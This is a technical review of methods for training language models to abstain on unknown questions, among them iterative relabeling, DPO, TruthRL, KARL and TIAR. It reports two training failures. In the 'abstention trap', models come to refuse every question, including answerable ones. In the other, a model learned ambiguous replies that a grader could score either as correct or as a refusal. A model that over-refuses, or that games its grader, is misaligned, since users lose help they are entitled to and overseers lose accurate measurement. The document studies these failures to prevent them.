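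Developers should use the forcing prompt from the first pass, before any refusal training. Che and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 91% of its answerable questions when it had no option to refuse, and only 51% when it had one. A developer who allowed refusal in the first pass and forced answers in the second would mistake much of this gap for learning.

Forcing answers can distort the labels in several ways, the most serious being that the model may refuse anyway. Pan and colleagues report that most models rarely refuse under their prompt, but they tested general-purpose models, and several rounds of training on "I don't know" could make refusals harder to override. Counting the remaining refusals as incorrect is reasonable in an evaluation. In a labeling pass, it marks known questions as unknown when the model refuses them, which is the error that forcing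 was meant to prevent. Developers should count these refusals separately. They can keep the old labels for the affected questions, or start the model's reply with words such as "The answer is" and sample the rest.

A model that has to choose between two options will be right half the time without knowing the answer, so a low threshold also puts many lucky guesses in the known set. The worked examples in the prompt matter too, because they can affect whether a model recalls a half-remembered fact, as Gekhman and colleagues found with their ten prompts.

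Researchers can measure the forcing prompt's own effect by comparing the labels the starting model gets under that prompt with those it gets under an ordinary prompt that doesn't mention refusal. If the starting model seldom refuses, the two sets of labels should match, apart from sampling noise. Any larger difference comes from the wording or the examples.

### What to carry over from one round to the next

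Each round of training can start from the previous round's model or from the original one. Continuing from the previous model takes less compute, because each round only has to correct what changed, but side effects build up. If the model develops a refusal habit or forgets facts in round one, those problems carry over into round two. Restarting from the original model clears them. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) retrains from the original model every round, so that the model can change a lot between rounds without over-optimizing on unreliable feedback.

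Training the original model on labels made with a later one can work because the later model shows what this kind of training run produces. If round one made the model able to answer a question, a second run from the same start probably will too, so the target should be the answer. Zhu and colleagues use a rehearsal run for the same reason, but here the forecast comes from a full run that included refusals. The forecast becomes less reliable as the new training set differs more from the old one.

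The reference model in DPO is typically the original model, but in iterative versions developers often replace it each round. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) uses the final model from the previous round, and *AIPO* (2024) also updates the reference every round.

Whether the reference model stays fixed or is updated between rounds determines whether the effects of successive rounds accumulate. Suppose the starting model refuses a question 20% of the time and otherwise gives a wrong answer, and one round of DPO, trained to its optimum, multiplies the odds of refusing by five. The refusal rate rises to 56%. If the reference stays fixed, a second round with the same pairs has the same optimum, so the rate remains at 56%. If the reference is reset to the latest model before each round, the next two rounds raise the rate to 86% and then 97%.

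Updating the reference model between rounds lets changes compound, which helps when the model doesn't know the answer to a question but also compounds the mistake when the label is wrong. A fixed reference is therefore the cautious choice while the labels are in doubt, though updating it allows larger changes when they are good. There is some evidence for updating it outside refusal training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which DPO with periodically refreshed data could beat fully online DPO when the reference was updated more often.

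*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that iterative DPO can cycle forever when preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). An answer key ranks correct answers above refusals and refusals above wrong answers, so a single question can't produce circular preferences.

Replacing all the old labels keeps the training set consistent with the current model but discards the information in earlier answers. If the model hasn't changed on a question, pooling ten answers from each of two passes gives a less noisy correctness rate than either pass alone. If the model has changed, pooling delays the label's correction. For example, a question that goes from 2 correct answers in 10 to 7 in 10 has a pooled rate of 45%, so with a threshold of 50% it stays labeled unknown. Pooling therefore suits questions whose two rates differ by no more than sampling noise would explain.

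Mixing old training examples with new ones is riskier in fine-tuning than in DPO. If the set contains both "I don't know" from round one and the correct answer from round two for the same question, fine-tuning pushes the model to give each about half the time. The corresponding DPO pairs don't contradict each other. In general preference training, *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) combined newly generated data with half of an existing preference set in each of three rounds. Every online method it compared used this mixture, so the results can't show whether mixing helped.

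Correcting the labels on training questions requires relabeling those same questions, but by then the model has trained on them, so its accuracy on them may no longer represent its general knowledge. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the trained questions but lowered it on held-out ones. Someone relabeling only the trained questions would have concluded that the model should refuse less, even though its lower accuracy on other questions was a reason to refuse more.

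Developers can avoid this by using new questions in each round. They can split the training set into three parts and label each part with the model that is about to train on it, so that no label is reused. This takes the same amount of sampling as labeling the whole set once. However, each round has only a third of the data, and the effect of a wrong target in round one stays in the weights unless later questions happen to counteract it.

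*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) used three successive splits in this way for a model that handles images, and got better overall results than single-stage DPO. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes DPO with a new batch sampled from the current model in each round. Under its assumptions, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, because each improved model generates more useful responses to learn from.

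For refusal training, it seems sensible for each round to combine mostly new questions with a sample of old ones, relabeled using forced answers to catch wrong targets.

### What published systems repeat

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports in its review of earlier work that iterative DPO, which collects new pairs with the updated model in each round, gave much stronger results than standard DPO on fixed pairs. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used iterative DPO to train refusal with fresh known and unknown labels in each round. Several systems are described as iterative or staged, but most repeat something other than the labeling.

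*ROI-Reasoning* (2026) comes close to relabeling between rounds of refusal training. It trains Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in stages to solve math problems within a budget. Before the refusal stage, it samples K solutions to each problem from the previous stage's model. If none is correct, the training target becomes "NA", a standard refusal. Otherwise, it keeps the correct solutions and updates the problem's difficulty tag. The labels are therefore fresh when refusal training begins. The sampled model hasn't yet learned to refuse, so learned refusals can't be mistaken for failures to solve a problem. They could be in a second pass after the refusal stage.

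Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, ran three full rounds of data generation and training. Their "unknown" questions are ones that nobody could answer as asked, because they are incomplete, ambiguous, about the future or based on a false assumption. In each round, the current model does the following:

- It rewrites ordinary questions from a pool of 5,568 into unanswerable ones, guided by 20 hand-written pairs.
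- It writes a response to each that explains why the question has no definite answer.
- It scores how much each new question and response differ from the original question and answer, and only examples scoring above 80 remain.

Fine-tuning on the 3,000 to 5,500 remaining examples produces the model for the next round. GPT-4 compared responses from the three-round model with those from earlier rounds. The table shows the share of comparisons the three-round model won.

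| Model | Test set | Against one round | Against two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | QnotA | 62.5% | 52.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | KUQP | 52.8% | 57.8% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | QnotA | 54.4% | 51.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | KUQP | 53.4% | 50.6% |

Each test set has 320 questions, so the standard error is just under 3 points, and only the 62.5% and the 57.8% are clearly better than a tie. As expected, the third round adds less than the second and third together in three of the four rows. The exception is Vicuna on KUQP, where it adds more. The researchers stopped after three rounds because further rounds brought no significant improvement and the filter was discarding more than half of the generated examples. They suspect that the fixed pool of source questions limited further gains.

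This is evidence that repeating the data generation can help a little, mostly in the early rounds. It doesn't test for label drift, because questions about the future are unanswerable whatever the model knows. Their labels therefore didn't need to change, and the refusal trap couldn't arise in the same form.

Piché, Milios and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, use "iterative" in a different sense. Their algorithm, ReSearch, repeats a search within a single data-building pass, and the model's weights stay the same throughout. When asked for a short biography, the model writes 16 versions and splits them into separate claims. It estimates how likely each claim is to be true from how well it agrees with the other versions. Claims that look likely enough go into the prompt for the next 16 versions. After three rounds there are 48 candidate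 biographies, plus a refusal.

A utility score ranks the responses. Each true claim adds 1, each false claim subtracts λ, and a refusal scores 0. The researchers set λ = ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is a target accuracy, so that a response with exactly that accuracy also scores 0. They used ρ = 0.5, which makes λ = 1. With ρ = 0.8, λ would be 4, so one false claim would cancel four true ones, and the model would refuse more.

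They then trained once on the ranked candidates. On biographies, DPO raised Llama 2 7B's share of accurate claims from 45% to 86%, its refusal rate from 1% to 52%, and its average utility from −1.14 to 4.65. On historical events, accuracy rose from 36% to 62%, with a refusal rate of 16%. A baseline that sampled all 48 candidates at once reached a utility of 3.04 on biographies after DPO. That baseline also ranked candidates by average accuracy instead of utility, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of searching in rounds.

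The researchers also asked the models about invented people and events, for which refusal is always right. On invented historical events, the Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the best candidates always refused, but the models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning rarely refused, even though they had higher utility on real events. The held-out set used for evaluation in any loop should include some invented items, because average scores can conceal this failure.

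By contrast, Xu and colleagues' reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF) labels only once. They sample from Llama 2-Chat 7B before training and build preference pairs from the results. They use the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then trains the language model against those scores. PPO samples new responses during training, but the pairs used to train the reward model on which questions deserve a refusal still come from the starting model.

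On arithmetic questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 59.4% to 11.9%, while the share of correct answers fell only from 36.1% to 31.9%. The researchers also tried PPO with a simple rule in place of the reward model. The rule gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. It graded every new response against the answer key, so its feedback never went out of date. PPO with this rule did worse, with 27.6% correct and 32.4% wrong.

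Up-to-date feedback is therefore not enough to beat a good one-off set of pairs. The comparison is confounded by a difference in training data, because the rule-based version trained only on questions with an answer key, while RLKF also used grade-school math problems without one. The comparison also dates from 2024, and later work on reinforcement learning with similar rewards, including TruthRL and KARL, has been more successful.

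*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* compares preference training with improving the data, in general fine-tuning where both the example responses and the human comparisons are unreliable. The usual approach is to fine-tune on the examples and then use the comparisons for DPO. The alternative uses the comparisons to decide whether a model-generated response should replace an example in the dataset, and then fine-tunes the original model again. It trains one model on each half of the dataset and uses each to propose replacements for the other half, so that neither relabels its own training data. It changes at most 15% of the dataset per round.

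Refining the data beat DPO, both with simulated supervisors and with people working under time pressure. The explanation is that when comparisons are unreliable, DPO can't fix much if the model stays close to the reference model, but the model learns the errors if it moves far away. Replacing examples without any comparison feedback made the results worse.

The equivalent in refusal training is to rewrite outdated "I don't know" targets and fine-tune the original model again, instead of adding rounds of DPO on top of the old targets. An answer key is more reliable than a hurried human comparison, so DPO's disadvantage should be smaller here. The disadvantage may persist for questions close to the threshold, whose labels are nearly random. Capping how many of those labels can change per round is an easy precaution.

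## Taking the label from the model's own answers at every reinforcement learning step

Relabeling between rounds leaves the labels up to one round behind the model. GRPO can cut that delay to a single training step, because the model already answers each question in the batch several times and a grader marks every rollout against the answer key. Those marks show how often the current model gets the question right, so developers don't need a separate labeling pass.

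A training method can reward each rollout for its own grade, without labeling the question. It can instead use the grades of the whole group of rollouts to label the question known or unknown, and let that label decide whether a refusal earns a reward or a penalty.

### A fixed reward with no labels

TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues, normally bases its reward on the grades alone. A correct answer earns +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is more than refusing earns when p is above one half. The three rewards are static, meaning they are the same for every question throughout training. The grades stay up to date because they come from the model's current answers.

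GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean reward. Here, the mean is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. A refusal earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Wei and colleagues describe any group with refusals and at least one correct answer as discouraging refusal, but that is true only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. In a group with 2 correct answers, 4 wrong ones and 2 refusals, the mean is −0.25, so the refusals have a positive advantage.

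The main experiments use CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved web pages. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's share of correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6% and cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%. R-Tuning reached 48.4% correct and 33.1% wrong. Changing the reward for a refusal from 0 to −0.5 or +0.5 shifted the balance between refusals and wrong answers, and both changes lowered truthfulness, which the paper defines as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

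The grader mattered more than the exact reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a rule-based one, the trained model gave almost no correct answers and refused about 96% of questions. This was probably because the rules marked correct answers wrong when they were worded unexpectedly, so the model appeared to have failed in many groups.

### Adding labels from one offline pass

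Wei and colleagues also tested a version that adds the known/unknown labels from their offline pass of 256 answers per question. A refusal of an unknown question earned +1 and any other response to it earned −1, even a correct answer, while known questions kept the usual rewards. They added the same labels to a binary reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The table shows averages over four benchmarks with retrieval.

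| Reward | Offline labels | Correct minus wrong | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | no | 4.5 | 47.7% |
| Binary | yes | 11.7 | 38.3% |
| +1, 0, −1 | no | 25.6 | 18.8% |
| +1, 0, −1 | yes | 23.2 | 18.9% |

The labels helped the binary reward, which otherwise never favors refusal. They slightly hurt the three-level reward. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because the labels stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

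The arithmetic of GRPO supports their explanation. Suppose a group for an "unknown" question contains only refusals and wrong answers. Their rewards are 0 and −1 without labels, and +1 and −1 with them. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale, so the advantages are identical. For known questions, the rewards are already identical. The two versions therefore differ only when the model correctly answers a question labeled unknown, which the version with labels penalizes.

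Any real gap between them must come from labels that don't fit the model being trained. Some of those labels may have been wrong from the start, because the offline pass used a temperature of 0.6 and training used 1.0, which produces more varied answers and could turn up correct ones that the pass missed. The gap is also only 2.4 points, and the paper reports no repeat runs, so this is only suggestive evidence that outdated labels cause harm.

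### Fixed pairs, refreshed pairs and online training

The same paper compares TruthRL with DPO, which trains on one fixed set of preference pairs, and with iterative DPO, which starts from the DPO model and builds new pairs in each iteration. All runs used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieval. The figures are averages over the four benchmarks, and the correct and refused shares are calculated from the published scores.

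| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed pairs | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% | −10.1 |
| Iteration 1 | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7.0% | −4.4 |
| Iteration 2 | 45.6% | 45.7% | 8.7% | −0.1 |
| Iteration 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 12.6 |
| Iteration 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% | −2.0 |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

Rebuilding the pairs helped for three iterations, but the fourth undid most of the gain. The third iteration matched TruthRL on correct answers but gave many more wrong ones. Wei and colleagues say they built the pairs "in the same way" each time, but they don't say whether they repeated the 256-sample labeling. The experiment may therefore have tested relabeling between rounds, or only fresh responses under old labels. TruthRL also uses a different training algorithm from DPO, so its lead alone doesn't show that fresher data helps.

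### KARL's label and reward

Gao and colleagues introduced KARL in April 2026 to make the label explicit and keep it current. For each question, the model produces eight rollouts. If any of them is correct, the question counts as known for that step; otherwise it counts as unknown. The reward depends on the label:

| Group of eight rollouts | Correct answer | Refusal | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
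| At least one correct (known) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None correct (unknown) | cannot occur | +1 | −1 |

The group with 2 correct answers, 4 wrong ones and 2 refusals shows how much the choice of reward matters. These are the advantages after normalization:

| Reward | Correct | Refusal | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static (+1, 0, −1) | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| KARL | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Offline label "unknown" (Wei and colleagues' variant) | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

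KARL discourages refusal here because two correct answers show that the model can sometimes answer correctly. An outdated "unknown" label instead encourages refusal and pushes the model away from those two answers.

String matching first picks out refusals, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model then grades the remaining answers. When Gao and colleagues instead let the grading model sort responses into all three classes, the trained model learned to write ambiguous replies that could pass as correct if they contained the answer and as refusals if they didn't.

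### Why a static reward can end in constant refusal

Gao and colleagues found that, early in training, the static reward can make refusals rise quickly while correct answers fall. With a batch size of 64, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct soon refused every question. All the responses within each group then received the same reward, so learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

They trace it to groups that contain only refusals and wrong answers. When they sampled eight responses per question from untrained Llama and Qwen models, these were the most common of the groups that affect refusal. In every such group, refusals have a positive advantage. The model therefore learns to refuse questions it often gets wrong, and it can start refusing questions it could answer.

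Group normalization makes the push larger than the rewards suggest. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, give a short proof. Take a group of G rollouts with k refusals, each earning 0, and G − k wrong answers, each earning −λ. The mean is −λ(G − k)/G and the standard deviation is λ√(k(G − k))/G. The penalty λ cancels, which leaves an advantage of

√((G − k)/k) for each refusal and −√(k/(G − k)) for each wrong answer.

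One refusal among eight rollouts therefore has an advantage of 2.65, and each of the seven wrong answers has −0.38, whether the penalty is 1 or 0.01. In these groups, a tiny penalty meant to keep the model answering pushes it toward refusal as strongly as a huge one.

Yang and colleagues saw the effect in agents that search a document collection. With a wrong-answer penalty of λ = 0.1, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. But within 50 steps, normalized GRPO drove the refusal rate on answerable questions to between 61% and 79%. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation restored the penalty's influence.

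Normalization isn't the only cause, since Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their analysis requires two other conditions. Answering every training question must lose reward on average, and the questions must share the parameters that control refusal, so that a change made for one affects the others.

With a penalty of 1, a model that answers every question loses reward if its wrong answers outnumber its correct ones. On Natural Questions, KARL's training set, prompting alone gave Llama 38.7% correct answers and 55.3% wrong ones. On CRAG with retrieval, correct answers slightly outnumbered wrong ones, which may explain why TruthRL stayed stable there.

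The collapse is easy to miss on a reward curve. If answering loses reward on average, refusing more often moves the mean reward up toward zero, so the curve rises as the model stops answering. Developers also need to track refusals, and ideally make the model answer a sample of the questions it refused.

Some GRPO implementations discard groups of rollouts whose rewards are all identical and sample new groups to replace them. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected push per rollout unchanged, so it can't repair the collapse. Waiting for the model to recover is also impractical, because Che and colleagues' single run with a 7-billion-parameter model recovered only after more than 6,000 steps, whereas KARL's one pass over 19,200 questions takes about 300 batches of 64.

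### The two training stages

KARL's label doesn't remove the trap. In a group with no correct answers, the reward for a refusal is +1 instead of 0, but after normalization the advantages are the same as under the static reward. The label changes the advantages only in groups with at least one correct answer. Gao and colleagues therefore added a training schedule.

1. In Stage I, the first half of training, half of the questions use KARL's reward. The other half use a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Groups without a correct answer then have equal rewards and teach nothing.
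2. In Stage II, every question uses KARL's reward, so the model learns to refuse the questions it still consistently gets wrong.

For a group with at least one correct answer, the binary reward and KARL's reward give identical advantages after normalization. Using the binary reward in Stage I therefore only removes the push toward refusal in groups without a correct answer. This delays some of the refusal training until the model has become better at answering.

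When Gao and colleagues used the binary reward for every question in Stage I, the model stopped refusing, so Stage II had no refusals to reward and the final refusal rate was zero. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps refusals in the sample another way, by offering "I don't know" as an option in the training prompt during the first phase and dropping the hint in the second.

### Results on Natural Questions

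The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions. The last column is Zhu and colleagues' Truthful Helpfulness Score, calculated from Gao and colleagues' results and multiplied by 100.

| Method | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Rely | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 44.3 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 | 49.3 | 11.9 |
| RLKF | 28.7 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 | 0.3 |
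| Binary reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 56.3 | 25.7 |
| Static reward (TruthRL) | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| KARL, online labels only | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 61.0 | 26.2 |
| KARL, Stage I only | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 | 65.4 | 28.6 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 66.8 | 31.0 |

The full method has the best score on both measures and answers more questions correctly than the starting model. Most of its lead over the static reward comes from the schedule, which added 5.8 points to Rely after online labels alone had raised it by 1.2.

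Even the 1.2-point difference in Rely is doubtful. With online labels, refusals were 3.6 points lower than with the static reward, but only 1.1 points of that became correct answers and 2.5 became wrong ones, so the Truthful Helpfulness Score fell slightly. The difference in Rely may also be smaller than the variation between runs. More binary-reward data in Stage I should reduce refusals, yet the refusal rate rose from 35.5% to 40.6% and then 47.0% as the binary share went from 25% to 50% and 75%. If factors other than the setting can change refusals that much, they could also produce a 1.2-point difference in Rely.

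Online labels did better on BioASQ, a biomedical set that neither model had trained on. Llama trained with the static reward answered 39.0% of these questions correctly and refused 57.0%. With online labels alone, it answered 52.7% correctly and refused 39.0%, while wrong answers rose from 4.0% to 8.3%. About three quarters of the refusals that disappeared became correct answers, so the static reward had taught the model to refuse many questions it could answer. On TriviaQA, the two rewards were nearly tied. Penalizing refusals in groups with a correct answer may therefore mainly affect how much refusal generalizes beyond the training set.

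The static reward uses no labels, so these results don't compare fresh labels with old ones. The missing experiment is KARL's reward with labels frozen at the start of training. The closest to it is Wei and colleagues' variant with offline labels, which scored 2.4 points lower than using no labels.

Huang and colleagues separately tested the any-correct label, with 16 rollouts per question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the grade-school math set GSM8K and added a label-based refusal reward to ordinary GRPO. Wrong answers fell from 15.2% to 9.2% of the test questions, while correct answers fell only from 84.6% to 84.3%. This shows that the label can teach well-placed refusals, but it doesn't show that the label works better than a static reward, because the baseline got no reward for refusing.

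### Supervised fine-tuning as a confound

KARL's Rely score is 17.5 points higher than R-Tuning's, but little of this gap comes from fresh labels. R-Tuning uses supervised fine-tuning and KARL uses reinforcement learning, which gave more correct answers on Natural Questions even without any refusal training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers gave 40.0% correct, and GRPO with the binary reward gave 56.3%.

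In a rough breakdown, switching from R-Tuning, which scores 49.3, to reinforcement learning with the static reward adds 10.5 points, online labels add 1.2, and the two-stage schedule adds 5.8. Adding the parts in another order might change their contributions, but the change of training method clearly contributes the most.

The comparison with RLKF has a similar problem, since Gao and colleagues implemented it as DPO on fixed pairs. KARL's lead over RLKF also depends on the model. On Natural Questions, KARL's Rely score was 16.8 points higher for Llama but only 1.9 points higher for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (51.3 versus 49.4). Qwen trained with the static reward did far worse, refusing 83.0% of the test set and scoring 26.0.

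### Noise in a label from a handful of rollouts

A label from one small group is noisy. If each rollout is correct with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains no correct one with probability (1 − p)^G. For three group sizes, the table shows KARL's results and this probability for a question the model gets right 10% of the time. It also shows the correctness rate at which a question is equally likely to be labeled known or unknown.

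| Group size | Chance of "unknown" at 10% | Even-odds rate | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Rely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 15.9% | 32.2 | 56.8 | 12.0 | 56.3 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 8.3% | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 66.8 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 4.2% | 41.8 | 42.2 | 16.0 | 66.2 |

Relabeling at every step with groups of four answers did worse than the static reward with groups of eight. Gao and colleagues blame false "unknown" labels, which reward the model for refusing questions it can answer. Increasing the group size from four to eight helped a great deal, but increasing it to sixteen didn't.

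One explanation is that groups of eight already avoid the most harmful mistakes. A question the model gets right 30% of the time is labeled unknown in 24% of groups of four, 6% of groups of eight and 0.3% of groups of 16. The remaining mistakes with groups of eight mostly concern questions the model nearly always gets wrong, where refusing is often sensible. Larger groups also loosen the definition of knowing. With 16 rollouts, a question the model gets right only 4% of the time counts as known about half the time, so the reward penalizes refusing to answer it.

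Huang and colleagues did find that larger groups helped, up to 16 answers per question. Their labels were right for 78.4%, 84.2% and 89.7% of GSM8K questions with groups of 4, 8 and 16, and for 72.1%, 79.5% and 85.3% of questions in the harder MATH set. Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer also rose with each increase in group size. They calculate with 95% confidence that the model's true success rate is below 31% when all eight answers are wrong and below 17% when all 16 are. An "unknown" label therefore means only that success is fairly unlikely.

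Refusals make the noise worse, because KARL doesn't force answers. Suppose the model gets a question right 80% of the time when it tries, but refuses it 90% of the time. Each rollout is then correct with probability 0.08, and 51% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. KARL labels the question unknown in those groups, and it rewards the refusals if any rollout is a wrong answer. This is the same self-confirming error that affects relabeling between rounds. Forcing a few answers per question would reveal the error but require extra sampling.

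KARL also makes only one pass over the data, so it labels each question once. Labeling mistakes can therefore average out only across similar questions. The labels follow the model's general ability as it trains, but they don't show how its ability to answer any one question changes.

### Switching time and question difficulty

The length of Stage I mainly sets how cautious the final model is.

| Share of training in Stage I | Rely | Wrong | Refused | Correct |
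|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 | 36.0 |
| A quarter | 64.8 | 18.5 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Half | 66.8 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 42.7 |
| Three quarters | 65.6 | 24.0 | 32.1 | 43.9 |
| All | 65.4 | 31.4 | 18.0 | 50.6 |

For switching times from a quarter onward, Rely varies by only two points, while the share of wrong answers ranges from 16.7% to 31.4%. A developer should therefore choose the switching time by how harmful a wrong answer would be, not by Rely. If Gao and colleagues picked the half-and-half setting from these same scores, some of its small lead may be luck.

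The difficulty of the training questions matters more. Gao and colleagues built a hard set, which the starting model answered correctly about 10% of the time, and an easy set, which it answered correctly about 90% of the time. Training on the hard set gave a Rely of 66.7, almost the same as with the standard data. Training on the easy set gave 48.9, with 0.5% refusals and 51.0% wrong answers. A question the model gets right 90% of the time almost never produces eight failures, so the easy set produced hardly any groups in which refusal was rewarded.

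These sets were built by sampling ten answers per question from the starting model. Developers with an unfamiliar set of questions may want to run a small offline pass like this to check that the set includes enough questions the model can't answer.

### TIAR: adjusting refusals by the success rate of attempts

KARL assigns the same label whether one or seven of eight answers are correct. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses p̂, the share of correct answers among the rollouts that attempt one. It starts from TruthRL's static reward and, after the usual normalization, adds λ(1 − 2p̂) to the advantage of each refusal. Here λ sets the strength of the adjustment. At the default λ of 1, a refusal's advantage rises by 1 if every attempt fails and falls by 1 if every attempt succeeds.

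They add the adjustment after normalization because changing the reward itself would shift the group's mean and standard deviation, which would weaken the signal for rare correct answers to hard questions. When they changed the reward instead, average accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%.

TIAR and KARL can change the advantage of a refusal in opposite directions. In the group with 2 correct answers, 4 wrong ones and 2 refusals, p̂ is one third, so TIAR raises that advantage from 0.30 to 0.63, while KARL lowers it to −0.58. They differ because TIAR favors refusal when the model is usually wrong, while KARL favors answering if the model is right even once. TIAR also strengthens refusals in groups without a correct answer, which are the groups that cause the abstention trap, although its 20-step training runs didn't collapse.

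The results show little benefit. Pan and colleagues trained on 656 CRAG questions and tested on the 31 question sets in AbstentionBench. They measured F1, which combines the share of the model's refusals that were warranted with the share of questions warranting refusal that it refused. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TIAR beat the static reward on 17 of the 31 sets, about what chance would produce, and average accuracy was 72.6% against 72.7%. Setting λ to 0.3 did worse than setting it to 0 or 1, which is hard to explain except by instability or chance, and each setting was run only once. AbstentionBench is also a weak test of whether a model knows which facts it can recall, because many of its questions are subjective, outdated or missing information.

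Like any correctness rate that excludes refusals, p̂ becomes unreliable when the model rarely attempts an answer. Che and colleagues propose removing refusal from training. Their model answers every question and earns a reward for each correct answer, while a linear readout of its internal state learns to predict whether the answer is right. Developers then choose a confidence threshold below which the deployed system refuses.

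With this design, the Qwen2.5-1.5B system would answer about 80% of well-known questions, up from 47%, and a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98%. The model attempts an answer in every rollout, so learned refusals can't hide which questions it can answer correctly.

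## Fresh self-consistency labels when there is no answer key

Every relabeling method so far has needed an answer key. Without one, developers can use self-consistency labels, which treat the model's most frequent answer as correct. Researchers call this the majority answer, even when it gets less than half the votes.

Majority voting works when a model's mistakes are spread across many different answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time. With enough samples, the correct answer gets the most votes. If the whole 60% goes to a single wrong answer, that answer gets the most votes instead, and more samples make this more certain.

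*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports the rank correlation between an answer's votes and its correctness, where 1 is a perfect ordering. With eight samples per problem, the correlation was 0.80 on the math set GSM8K and 0.68 on the harder MATH set. With two samples, it was only 0.39 on GSM8K.

### Training on the most frequent answer

Self-consistency preference optimization, or ScPO, uses these votes to build preference pairs. One round goes as follows.

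1. Collect problems without answers. A language model writes extra ones, using existing problems as examples.
2. Sample k responses to each problem from the current model, each with its reasoning and a final answer. On math, k is 8.
3. Count the votes V(y) for each response y, meaning the number of responses with the same final answer.
4. Drop the problem if its top answer has too few votes. The first-round minimum is half.
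5. Pair a response that gives the most frequent answer, y⁺, with one that gives the least frequent, y⁻.
6. Weight the pair by its vote margin, w = (V(y⁺) − V(y⁻))/k. A 6-to-1 split among eight responses gets a weight of 0.625.
7. Train on all the pairs, then return to step 2 with the new model.

For each pair, training minimizes

w × [DPO loss − (α/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺)],

where |y⁺| is the length of the preferred response and α is 1. The second term directly raises the probability of the preferred response. The reference model in the DPO loss is the model from the start of the round.

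The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, in percent, for a single greedy answer and for the majority answer among eight samples.

| Model | GSM8K, single | GSM8K, majority | MATH, single | MATH, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 41.2 | 51.8 or 58.8 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| Round 1 | 61.0 | 71.5 | 17.4 | 25.7 |
| Round 2 | 63.9 | 71.1 | 19.7 | 24.6 |
| Round 3 | 64.2 | 70.8 | 19.8 | 24.7 |

The paper gives two different figures for the starting model's majority accuracy on GSM8K. A comparable method that built its pairs with an answer key reached 64.3% on GSM8K and 20.3% on MATH after two rounds, so building them from votes worked almost as well. Weighting by the vote margin added about one to two and a half points.

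The majority columns matter more for labeling, because the next round trains on the majority answer. That answer's accuracy stopped improving after the first round, but its share of the votes kept rising with each round. Later rounds mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

ScPO trains models to answer questions but does not teach them to refuse. It removes problems with scattered votes from the training set, and no response in any pair is "I don't know".

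### From a vote share to a known/unknown label

Step 4 already sorts questions the way refusal training needs. A question is known if the top answer's vote share, V(y⁺)/k, reaches a threshold τ. The preference pairs are built as with an answer key, except that the majority answer replaces the correct one and any sampled answer replaces the wrong one. Xu and colleagues built such pairs once, from the starting model. Repeating the vote with each round's model would keep the labels fresh.

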